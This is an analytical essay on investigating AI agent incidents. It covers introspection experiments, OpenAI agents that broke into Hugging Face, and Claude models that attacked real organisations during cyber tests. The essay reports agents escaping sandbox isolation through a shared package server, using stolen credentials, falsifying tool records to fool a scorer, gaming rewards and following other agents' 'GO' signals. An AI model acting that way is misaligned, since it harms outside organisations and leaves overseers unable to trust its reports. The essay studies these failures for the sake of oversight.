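These numbers come from a model that had been told what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 trials out of 50 suggested introspection. Even in successful trials, Lindsey could verify only that the model had detected a concept and named it correctly. The model often added that the thought felt intrusive or overly intense, and Lindsey warns that it may have made this up. Opus 4.1 is now several generations old, and since it and Opus 4 were the study's most capable models and did best, newer ones may do better.

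Another of Lindsey's experiments more closely resembles an incident. Researchers inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation, then asked the model whether the word was intentional. Normally it responded that the word was an accident. But if the researchers had also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations for the text before the word, it responded that the word was intentional.

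That result is good evidence that a model can consult its earlier activations when it explains its earlier output. It also shows that such an explanation can be false, since the model claimed to have intended an act it hadn't performed. It made that claim because its activations fitted the act.

### Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

Philosophers say that a person has privileged access to a mental state if they can know it in a way that nobody else can. For example, you can know that you are hungry without watching yourself eat. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses this idea to distinguish self-reports that depend on internal states from those that anybody could infer from public evidence. A simple test of this is to ask a different model the same question.

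Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether models can predict their own behaviour. They asked a model how it would respond in a hypothetical situation, for example what the second character of its answer would be or whether it would choose the option that brings more wealth. They then ran the situation and compared the model's response with its prediction. Before training, models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. They therefore trained Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained GPT-4o, a stronger model, on the same examples of Llama's behaviour.

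On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself at 49.4%, and Llama predicted GPT-4o at 36.6%. A difference in general ability can't explain these results, because each model predicted itself better than the other model did. With more examples, accuracy at predicting the other model levelled off at about 35%.

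Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found the opposite. They asked 21 open models which of two sentences was grammatical, or which of two words was the more likely continuation. The probabilities a model assigns to the text directly measure its internal knowledge on these questions. If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match another model's. The answers did match better, but only to the extent that the two models differed. A model's answers matched the probabilities of a nearly identical model, trained from a different random starting point, about as well as its own.

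The two studies don't quite contradict each other. Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves, while Song and colleagues didn't. Song and colleagues also compared closely related models, whereas Llama and GPT-4o differ in so many ways that Llama's advantage may partly reflect a poor match between the two models. A deployed agent hasn't normally been trained on 30,000 examples to predict itself, so on this point it is closer to the models Song and colleagues studied.

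Binder and colleagues also found that models failed to predict their own behaviour when it was long, such as writing a film review, and an agent's run is much longer. Models also lost their advantage in predicting themselves when the task was to predict whether a model would change its answer after a question like "Are you sure?". Llama correctly predicted whether it would change its answer 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o correctly predicted this about Llama 76.5% of the time. This task is the closest in the study to an investigator's question, because it concerns what influenced the model.

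Some apparent introspection doesn't require access to a model's internals. A model can read a sentence it has written and judge whether its temperature setting was high or low, but *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) found that another model judged the temperature just as well from the same text.

### The dispute of 2026

Lindsey's results set off a series of replications, and researchers still disagree about what they mean.

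Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two very large open models. Qwen3-235B detected up to 54% of the injections, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14%. Of its wrong answers, 74.8% were "apple". If the model had partly detected the content, its wrong answers should have resembled the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is, and then fill in a likely answer. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own behavior.

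Injection also made Qwen answer yes to some odd questions. At one setting where it detected injections well, it reported feeling that it had hands in 29% of trials and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16%. It reported injected thoughts more often than it said yes to either of these questions, so the detection effect is real but smaller than the raw detection rate suggests.

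*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied how the open model Gemma 3 27B detects internal disturbances. Some features respond to many kinds of disturbance and, when active, suppress other features that produce a default answer of "no". This circuit develops during post-training, which also teaches models to deny having thoughts and so hides some of what they can detect. When researchers removed the pattern of activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. A model's statement that it noticed nothing may therefore reflect how its developer taught it to talk about itself.

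Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that models can tell injected trials from ordinary ones, but question what the models detect. In Lindsey's design, "somebody changed my activations" and "something is odd here" are true on the same trials, so a correct report doesn't show which one the model detected. Singh and colleagues added trials that left the activations unchanged but used the prompt to tell the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these as injected thoughts. Even when the models could choose between a manipulated prompt, an injected thought and neither, they couldn't tell the two kinds of interference apart.

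An investigator most wants to know whether the cause of an incident was in the agent's environment or in its weights. If the database agent followed an instruction hidden in a file, the cause was in the environment, and if it had a habit of looking for other logins, the cause was in the weights. When a model confuses the influence of its prompt with the influence of its weights, its explanation is weak evidence of which one caused the incident.

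Singh and colleagues point out that a simple alarm that goes off whenever activations become unusually large would pass Lindsey's test, and nobody would call that introspection. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, use the word differently and count detecting an internal change as introspective access as long as the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the change. Investigators don't need to settle this disagreement, because neither side claims that the alarm identifies the reason for an action.

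Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found no ability in eight open models to detect changes to their own computation. In over 78,000 measurements, Ferrara altered part of a model's computation and asked the model whether anything had changed. The models rated an altered run as more suspicious than an unaltered one with probability 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing. Yet probes trained on the activations of two of the models identified altered runs with 75% and 95.8% accuracy, and a model fine-tuned to report such changes did so almost perfectly. The activations contained information about the changes that didn't reach the models' answers. One model gave the same yes-or-no answer every time but was less confident in it when its computation had been altered.

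Ferrara's models had at most 15 billion parameters, while Lederman and Mahowald's had 235 and 405 billion, so size may explain part of the difference. A model that fails one such test may also pass another because the result depends on where the intervention is made. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a 32-billion-parameter model's activations for one of nine sentences and asked it which one. The model was right 89.6% of the time when they made the change in the first layer and 37.7% when they made it a few layers later.

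The wording of the question can also change the answer. Zou and colleagues asked models to name the altered position in a list or answer "none". On unaltered lists, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "none" in 97% of cases when the positions were labelled with letters in alphabetical order, but in only 13% when they were labelled with digits in shuffled order. An investigator who questions an agent should therefore ask the same question in several ways before drawing conclusions from a reply.

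### From an injected word to a real deletion

On the most favourable reading, these experiments show that a large model can sometimes detect and name a foreign thought. That thought is a single concept that the researchers have made unusually strong, and the model is looking for it at the time. A deletion, by contrast, results from many ordinary states over a long run, none of which need stand out.

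"I deleted the tables because I wanted to finish the job" is a claim about cause. Even a model with perfect access to its activations could report only that it represented that aim, not what it would have done without it. Researchers can find that out by steering the model's activations, but the agent can't go back and steer its own.

Rubin and colleagues also found that a simple probe could identify the altered sentence even in an untrained network with random weights, with 37% accuracy compared with 11% for shuffled labels. The trace is so easy to read that a model can report it without any general ability to inspect its reasoning.

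When a model can't account for something in its own output, it tends to give an ordinary reason for it. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers changed words in a model's answer while it was still writing. All 19 models registered the change internally, since they assigned lower probabilities to the text that followed, but almost none reported tampering. Those that mentioned the anomaly attributed it to a typo, a joke or an error in the user's question. An agent that finds a delete command it can't explain in its history may well do the same and say, for example, "I panicked."

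### Teaching models to report on themselves

If models don't explain themselves reliably, developers could train them to. In autumn 2026, two studies showed what can go wrong.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model to make choices on behalf of invented characters, such as one who cares a lot about a washing machine's noise and little about its price. The training data included the characters' choices but not the weights behind them. The researchers then asked the model how much each attribute mattered. Early in training, its choices correlated with the hidden preferences at 0.82, but its descriptions of its own choices reached only 0.25. Later in training, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. So a model can act on a preference long before it can describe it, and smaller models never learned to describe theirs accurately.

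They also measured grounding without reading the reports. The parts of the network that mattered for choosing overlapped more with the parts that mattered for reporting in models that described themselves accurately (similarity 0.34) than in models that acted the same way but described themselves badly (0.08). An investigator with access to the weights might one day use this to check whether an agent's explanation depends on the same parts of the network as its behaviour. So far it has worked on simple preferences that researchers planted.

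Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained small models to report the activation of one of their own neurons. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports were accurate on normal text, but when the researchers set the neuron to a different value, the reports no longer followed it for most positions in the model. The models had learned to predict the neuron's activation from other signals that usually go with it, which Tang and colleagues call causal bypass. Training on examples in which the researchers had changed the neuron at random largely fixed the problem, although the skill didn't carry over to neurons the models hadn't been trained to report.

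A developer who trains an agent to explain its mistakes could produce the same fault on a larger scale. If the training rewards explanations that human graders accept, the agent will learn which explanations people accept. Its accounts will be right in ordinary cases and wrong in the unusual ones, which are the ones that get investigated.

OpenAI has tried a narrower kind of self-report. In research published in December 2025, it trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow each answer with a confession, stating which instructions it had to follow and whether it had complied. The reward for the confession depended only on honesty and didn't affect the reward for the answer, so admitting a violation carried no penalty. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average.

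That figure is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model had misbehaved in 20% of them, 4.4% would mean that it hid 22% of its misbehaviour. Such confessions help investigators find incidents by drawing attention to runs that nobody would otherwise have read. Investigators can then usually confirm from the transcript that the agent broke a rule. But a model could do very well in OpenAI's tests by reading its own transcript carefully, so a good result doesn't show that it can correctly explain why it broke the rule.

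### Testing the agent against an outside model

An investigator can use replays to find out whether this agent's account of this incident is any better than an outsider's. The investigator doesn't also have to settle whether models can introspect.

The engineer first lists some changes to the run and asks the agent, with its full history in place, how often it would delete the tables with each change. A different model gets the same transcript and questions. Then the engineer replays the run with each change. In this invented example, both models are told that the agent deletes the production tables in 30% of unchanged replays, and the agent has explained that it was rushing because the user wanted the job done quickly.

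| Change | Agent's forecast | Outside model's forecast | Replay result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove "quickly" from the request | 5% | 20% | 29% |
| Name the test server | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Use a credential limited to the test database | 0% | 5% | 6% |

The agent's forecasts are off by about 12 percentage points on average, and the outside model's by 5. The first row also refutes the agent's explanation, since removing the hurry changed almost nothing. Three forecasts are too few to rank the agent against the outside model. That would take a dozen or more changes, or several incidents involving the same agent.

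If the agent forecasts better than the outsider, the engineer has to rule out that it is just better at reading transcripts. Binder and colleagues dealt with this by swapping the models' roles, and a company could do the same by having each model forecast the other's incidents. Song and colleagues' work supports choosing an outsider that resembles the agent as closely as possible, such as the previous version of the same model. If the agent forecasts only as well as the outsider, its account is one more reading of the transcript, which can suggest a hypothesis to test, as an engineer's reading can.

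Two checks take less work and are worth doing first. The engineer can ask for the explanation 20 times from the same point. If the agent blames panic in seven answers, a misread address in six and a wish to save time in the rest, no single answer deserves much trust. The engineer can also restore the run to the moment before the deletion and ask a copy of the agent which server it is connected to. That copy hasn't seen the damage or the complaint, so it has no reason to apologise. The question might make the copy more careful, so the engineer should discard it afterwards and not count it in the deletion rate.

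### When the innocent confess too

Suppose an investigator starts with a 20% chance that the database agent knew it was breaking a rule. Asked about the deletion, the agent writes that it knew and did it anyway. Developers train models to be agreeable and to take responsibility, so an agent that had made an honest mistake might write the same thing to an upset customer. Say that agents that knew confess 90% of the time and agents that didn't know confess 75% of the time. The likelihood ratio is

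90 / 75 = 1.2

The odds rise from 1:4 to 1.2:4, which raises the probability from 20% to 23%. An equally frank sentence in the reasoning before the deletion raised the probability to 86%.

With these rates, a denial would be more informative than a confession. Only 10% of knowing agents deny it, compared with 25% of innocent ones, so the likelihood ratio is 0.4 and the probability that the agent knew falls to 9%. This assumes that knowing agents are as forthcoming as in the example. If they denied it as often as innocent ones, a denial would not change the probability.

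The investigator can measure the second rate. In an isolated copy of the systems, an engineer labels the database as the test database everywhere the agent can see, lets the agent delete it as instructed, and then tells the agent that it has destroyed the company's orders. Every agent in these runs is innocent, so if 150 out of 200 confess to having known, the false confession rate is between about 69% and 80%. The rate among agents that knew is harder to measure because it requires an agent known to be guilty, like the one with secret instructions to misdirect a friend's repayment.

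Asking the same agent for ten confessions doesn't help, because they aren't independent. A confession can help if it includes a detail that isn't in the transcript and that somebody can check. For example, if the agent adds that it saved a copy of the administrator's credential in another folder, and investigators find the copy there, they have a new fact. The evidence is then the file itself, which would be just as strong if a colleague had found it.

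## Two investigations of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability internally, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that outsiders soon asked for details, including how the model had rationalised its behaviour. OpenAI promised a technical report and published it on August 26, the same day that three outside researchers published a separate one.

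### What happened

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox that was supposed to cut it off from the internet and the other agents. But they all installed software from the same internal package server, and on July 8 agents began using it to leave each other messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the main message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face to look for material about the test.

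According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents used login credentials they found on the internet, ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on July 19 and connected it to the break-in a day later. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release was responsible for most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model which was running with reduced safeguards, played a smaller part.

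OpenAI's investigators had access to the training runs, the network logs and the company's engineers, so their report is the better source on how the agents got in and what training had rewarded. The outside researchers concentrated on what the agents did and wrote. They didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out and didn't check its claims. OpenAI supplied the data for both investigations and drew on the outside researchers' findings in its own report, so agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than agreement between independent investigations would be.

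### How the outside evidence grew

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The investigators had planned a single two-day visit. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

The investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and soon had about 285. On a second visit, they tested how complete this set was by drawing 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the investigators matched only three of those to an agent. OpenAI matched six after a more detailed search. In a larger check of about 300 messages about the attack, OpenAI could trace 25%. It had picked the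 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which left out most of the agents' activity.

For the third visit, OpenAI supplied all 1,196 transcripts that matched a search for the message board. With the earlier set, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, all with the original chain of thought. They also had 1.2 million entries from the board, most of them fragments of about 6,000 files, along with about 63,000 messages.

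They drew another 100 messages, traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six more only to an agent, and could not trace the last one. They conclude that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of it. A sample of 100 supports these figures only roughly. Up to about 5% of messages could have come from agents outside the set, and the transcripts could contain between about 86% and 97% of the activity.

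The sample also came entirely from one message board. OpenAI estimates that this board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised communication on the package server, but agents sometimes exchanged files through outside services.

### What the records lacked

Most of the transcripts were missing short stretches, partly because a sandbox sometimes restarted and wiped its recent history, and an unknown number ended early. None recorded the times of individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues estimated them from moments when an agent saw the time, for example in a website's reply. When they hid about 139,000 known times and tried to recover them, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. But this test was easier than dating an action in a long stretch without known times, because known times tend to cluster. The estimates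 are accurate enough to show that hundreds of agents turned to the attack within a few hours, but not always to establish which of two agents made a discovery first.

OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, a day after agents gained administrator rights that might have let them alter it. The investigators found only failed attempts to delete messages, but they had no transcripts from July 19.

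The outside investigators also couldn't query the main model. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. The investigators therefore couldn't run a counterfactual replay with the model, which was behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. Their report provides strong evidence of what the agents did and the reasons they wrote down, but it can't establish by experiment which of those reasons influenced their actions.

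### Transcripts that agents had falsified

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain tool records that agents falsified. Some show a different command from the one that ran, or an output that the recorded command couldn't have produced. All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, and the preparations for them were visible in the transcripts. The real number is probably higher, since their search missed some falsifications that they found in other ways.

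The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer. They had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed the scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

OpenAI also found attempts to tamper with records, but reported that none of those it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". This is hard to reconcile with 96 falsified transcripts. Both can be true if OpenAI keeps a separate record for graders and monitors that the agents couldn't reach, or if it means only that no agent changed a log entry after it was written. The falsified records were already false when they were logged, and although agents did try to erase earlier entries, the outside investigators saw no sign that any succeeded.

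OpenAI's statement is wrong if graders and monitors would have read the same transcripts that the investigators received. Wijk and colleagues guess that a scoring model would have read transcripts like theirs if OpenAI had used one. In these tests, however, OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors weren't running and its grader didn't review transcripts. Until OpenAI specifies which log it means, the outside investigators' finding deserves more weight because it rests on specific transcripts that somebody can check.

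Both investigations could have missed a more careful falsification. The outside researchers could partly guard against this by comparing transcripts with the agents' reasoning and with the message board where agents announced their successes. They searched for agents planning to falsify their own chains of thought and found none.

### AI analysts as investigators

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which often managed subagents. The work used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

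The analysts made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time. One left out a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to accept the point of view of the agent they were reading about. For example, one agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first had made the submission sound too bad, since other agents on the message board had approved it.

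GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but aren't confident that they would have.

These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. Once an analyst points to a false tool output, a person can confirm it in the transcript. It is much harder to confirm that 1,300 transcripts contain almost no attempts to deceive humans. An analyst that makes excuses for agents would miss such attempts, and the first search for deception had missed the falsified tool records. OpenAI also found little evidence that agents tried to thwart human reviewers, but its investigation too relied on large-scale automated reviews of reasoning.

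Investigators can measure how often an AI analyst misses deceptions by planting known cases among the transcripts. If it flags 40 of 50 planted cases, its estimated miss rate is about 20%, with a 95% interval from 11% to 33%. Repeating the search with another developer's model would also help, because that model would be less likely to make the same errors as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The causes, part by part

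OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the agents' behaviour to reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication and agents adopting goals from one another. It also faults the safeguards in the company's internal tests. The evidence for these factors varies in strength.

| Part | Contributing factor | Main evidence | Experiment that would test it |
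|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Impossible tasks | 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were ones no model had solved | Give agents only solvable tasks, with the same budgets |
| Environment | Shared package server | Messages between supposedly isolated agents passed through it | Give each agent its own server |
| Environment | Messages from other agents | Over 90% of agents already on the board joined the attack | Resample runs with the messages removed |
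| Scaffold | Very large reasoning budgets | Agents with more reasoning effort used the board more | Vary the budget on the same tasks |
| Weights | Persistence and cheating rewarded in training | Related behaviour increased during training | Retrain without those rewards |

No model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet these tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Part of the gap may be because agents on unsolvable tasks ran longer and had more time to find the board. The ExploitGym developers put the share of impossible tasks at 30% to 40%. Their figure may be higher because they counted tasks that an agent can't solve through the intended flaw, whereas OpenAI's grader accepted a flag however the agent got it.

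In early July, agents using an earlier message board overloaded the package server, and OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages and closed one security hole. Testing resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents had found another way to leave messages. The rebuild was an unplanned experiment, and it showed that neither the old messages nor that hole was necessary for the behaviour. However, the main model had been in training while an earlier board existed, and wiping the server couldn't undo anything it had learned then.

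OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The combination may have been rare, but agents had been leaving each other messages during training since May.

The messages also seem to have changed individual agents' decisions. One agent reasoned that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued.

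OpenAI's evidence about training comes from a retrospective review of the models' reasoning and actions. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. Attempts to probe infrastructure became more common over a training run that contributed to the main model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but the more serious kinds increased sharply.

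OpenAI's explanation is plausible because rewarding such behaviour should make it more common. But a model may also probe its surroundings more as it gets better at finding weaknesses. OpenAI has not reported retraining a model without the faulty rewards, and it says in its summary post only that the reinforcement "may have contributed".

A comparison of the two models could have provided more evidence about the weights. The search for the message board found 1,074 transcripts from the internal model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which model was more likely to join without knowing how many agents OpenAI launched on each model and with what budgets.

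The people responsible for the tests also had chances to stop them. A team at OpenAI saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, responders linked suspicious network activity to ExploitGym and the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. The leaders who handled the outage in July didn't know how significant the board was. OpenAI's technical report says some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, while its summary post says they "should" have. The company also calculated that its current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, although it had improved those monitors with the incident in mind.

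### The hundredfold drop

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI found that the rate can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with the scaffold and system prompt that customers get instead of the lighter set-up used for research models. If the result holds, the research set-up was a major cause of the behaviour.

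The weights could still have been a major cause. Suppose one model compromises outside systems in 20% of runs with the research set-up and 0.2% with the production set-up, while another does so in 0.2% of runs with either. Changing either the model or the set-up would then prevent 99% of the attacks that the first model carries out in the research set-up, so each could be called responsible for 99% of them. OpenAI would have to run different models in the same research set-up to learn how much the weights mattered.

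The finding is also preliminary. OpenAI doesn't name the model it tested, and it had shut down the main model by July 25, so the figure may be for a different model. It changed the scaffold and the prompt together, so it is unclear whether a few sentences about staying within bounds would have been enough. The technical report calls the production scaffold ChatGPT's in one passage and Codex's in another. A production scaffold might also give the agent less time, or make the run look more like real use, and either could lower the rate.

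OpenAI gives no counts, and it takes many runs to establish a hundredfold drop. If agents compromised outside systems in 5% of baseline runs, OpenAI would need about 6,000 production runs with no such compromise to be 95% confident of a drop that large. If the baseline rate were 50%, it would need about 600.

The result is still useful to customers because it suggests that their set-up is much safer than the one in the incident. It is less reassuring about a developer's internal tests, which often omit such protections to measure what a model can do. Customers who build a different scaffold also can't assume the same reduction.

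### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues had an AI analyst read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and label the reasons each agent gave. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason the agent gave for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or other agents' runs | 89 |
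| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the analyst had to choose one main motive per agent, it picked the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' runs for about 30%. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions in its technical report, but says in its summary post that most agents already had the correct flag and that many kept going because they thought the flag alone wouldn't count.

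How to prevent another attack depends on what the agents were trying to do. If they were looking for answers, OpenAI should keep answers out of their reach. If they were trying to get past a check that didn't exist, OpenAI could tell them truthfully how the scorer works. Agents that already had the flag would then probably submit it and stop. They would still be cheating, but they would have no reason to attack another company. OpenAI could try this with GPT-5.6 Sol in an isolated copy of the environment.

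The counts are a weak basis for choosing between these explanations. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully, and they consider the two leading motives hard to tell apart. The agents counted all joined in the same hour, when many were reacting to the same news on the board, so agents that joined earlier or later may have had other reasons. The labels also cover only the reasons that agents wrote down.

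The evidence that agents knew the attack was unauthorised is better. Wijk and colleagues checked 10 to 30 transcripts and often found agents writing that their own or other agents' actions were unintended. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The agents wrote such statements before or during the attack, which makes misalignment a better description than mistake for those agents. A few agents refused to take part. Another agent vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering, although it had found the credentials used in the attack.

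### The questions OpenAI left out

The outside investigators worked from seven agreed questions about the models, their instructions, actions and reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and the role of ExploitGym. Six resembled questions in METR's earlier proposal for such investigations, and OpenAI added the one about ExploitGym. The agreed period, June 26 to July 13, excluded the first message boards in May and the agents' later takeover of parts of OpenAI's infrastructure.

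The outside investigation's scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation had worked. The public therefore has to rely on OpenAI alone for the part of the explanation that concerns the weights.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the outside report. The investigators' private version had more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the outside report, and the investigators had to paraphrase others. They also changed some of the emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments on drafts. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted in the text.

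Critics argued that an investigation on these terms can't be called independent, because the company under investigation chose the questions, controlled the evidence and could refuse to invite the same people next time. Some thought the researchers should have withdrawn once they learned they couldn't examine how the agents first began to cooperate. Others thought three people were far too few.

Wijk and colleagues concede part of this. They write that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that fear of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They took no payment apart from the computing credits, and they stand by their conclusions. They also credit OpenAI with inviting them back twice and giving them much more data than they had at first.

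The extra visits made a large difference, because after the planned two days the investigators had seen only a minority of the attack and hadn't yet discovered the falsified tool records. OpenAI let them publish the finding about falsified records even though it fits poorly with OpenAI's own report, which is some evidence that the company didn't simply remove whatever was embarrassing. But the terms could still have kept the investigators from learning something worse, since they had no right to demand data or to pursue a question that OpenAI had excluded.

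## How the diagnosis of the Claude cybersecurity incidents changed

When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, 2026, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests. It soon found that they had, and at first it mostly blamed a faulty test environment. About six weeks later, it also blamed the models. The transcripts of the first three incidents had not changed, but Anthropic had since run experiments on them. Like OpenAI's, these incidents happened in testing, with the usual cyber safeguards switched off.

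### July: a faulty test environment

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of a total of three real organisations. As in OpenAI's ExploitGym test, each agent had to retrieve a flag, this time from a made-up company's machine. The prompt wrongly described the environment as a simulation without internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the exercises. The prompt also put no limits on where the agent could look.

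| Model | What it did | What it did about signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided it was simulated |
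| Internal research model | Lost its target and broke into another organisation's application | Recognised that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that the models had trusted a false statement, arguably with good reason, and had pursued no goal beyond the exercise. It was also encouraged that the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself.

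Part of this diagnosis has held up. The agents couldn't have reached anyone without an internet connection, and establishing that doesn't require a replay. But the connection explains only what made the attacks possible. To explain why the models went ahead, Anthropic's report relied on what they had written about their surroundings. The report came out one week after the review began.

### September: a wider search

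Anthropic's September 9 assessment added a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's machine. The agentic search used in the July review had missed a set of relevant transcripts. Staff found them in August while assembling transcripts for an outside investigation by METR.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Rediscovering the four known incidents is only a limited check on the search, because a search that catches half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.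 In the OpenAI investigation, GPT-5.6 Sol too readily accepted the point of view of the agents it read about, and Claude may have the same weakness.

### The agent that couldn't quit

The Opus 4.6 run is the clearest scaffold failure of the four. The agent accidentally cut off its own target, which made the exercise impossible. It recognised this and issued the command for abandoning the task, but a configuration error in Anthropic's test software prevented the command from working. The agent tried to give up seven more times. Meanwhile, it looked for other ways to finish, reached the internet, gained administrator access to a third party's machine and read one person's personal information.

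The faulty command was a cause of the incident, because the run would have ended before the attack if the command had worked the first time. It wasn't the only cause, since being unable to quit didn't force the agent to break into a stranger's machine. Anthropic found that the agent treated its targets as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages and never questioned whether it had permission. It also never described its surroundings as a simulation, so this incident doesn't fit the July explanation.

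Anthropic didn't replay this run, but it did replay the internal research model's run, in which the model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. Researchers edited the instructions so that the model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of losing the target. A working exit like this is easy to add and would probably have prevented both incidents.

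### Whether Claude believed in the simulation

If Mythos 5 published the package because it thought the internet was simulated, as the July account held, stronger signs of a real internet should have made it less likely to go ahead. Anthropic tested this by replaying the run from two points with edits to what the model had just read. At the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, signs of a real network raised the share of replays in which it wrote that its target might be real, from about 11% to 88%. But the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%.

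When researchers removed the uncertainty by adding a line stating that the host was on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the last thing it read was a reminder of which systems were in scope, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came after the reminder.

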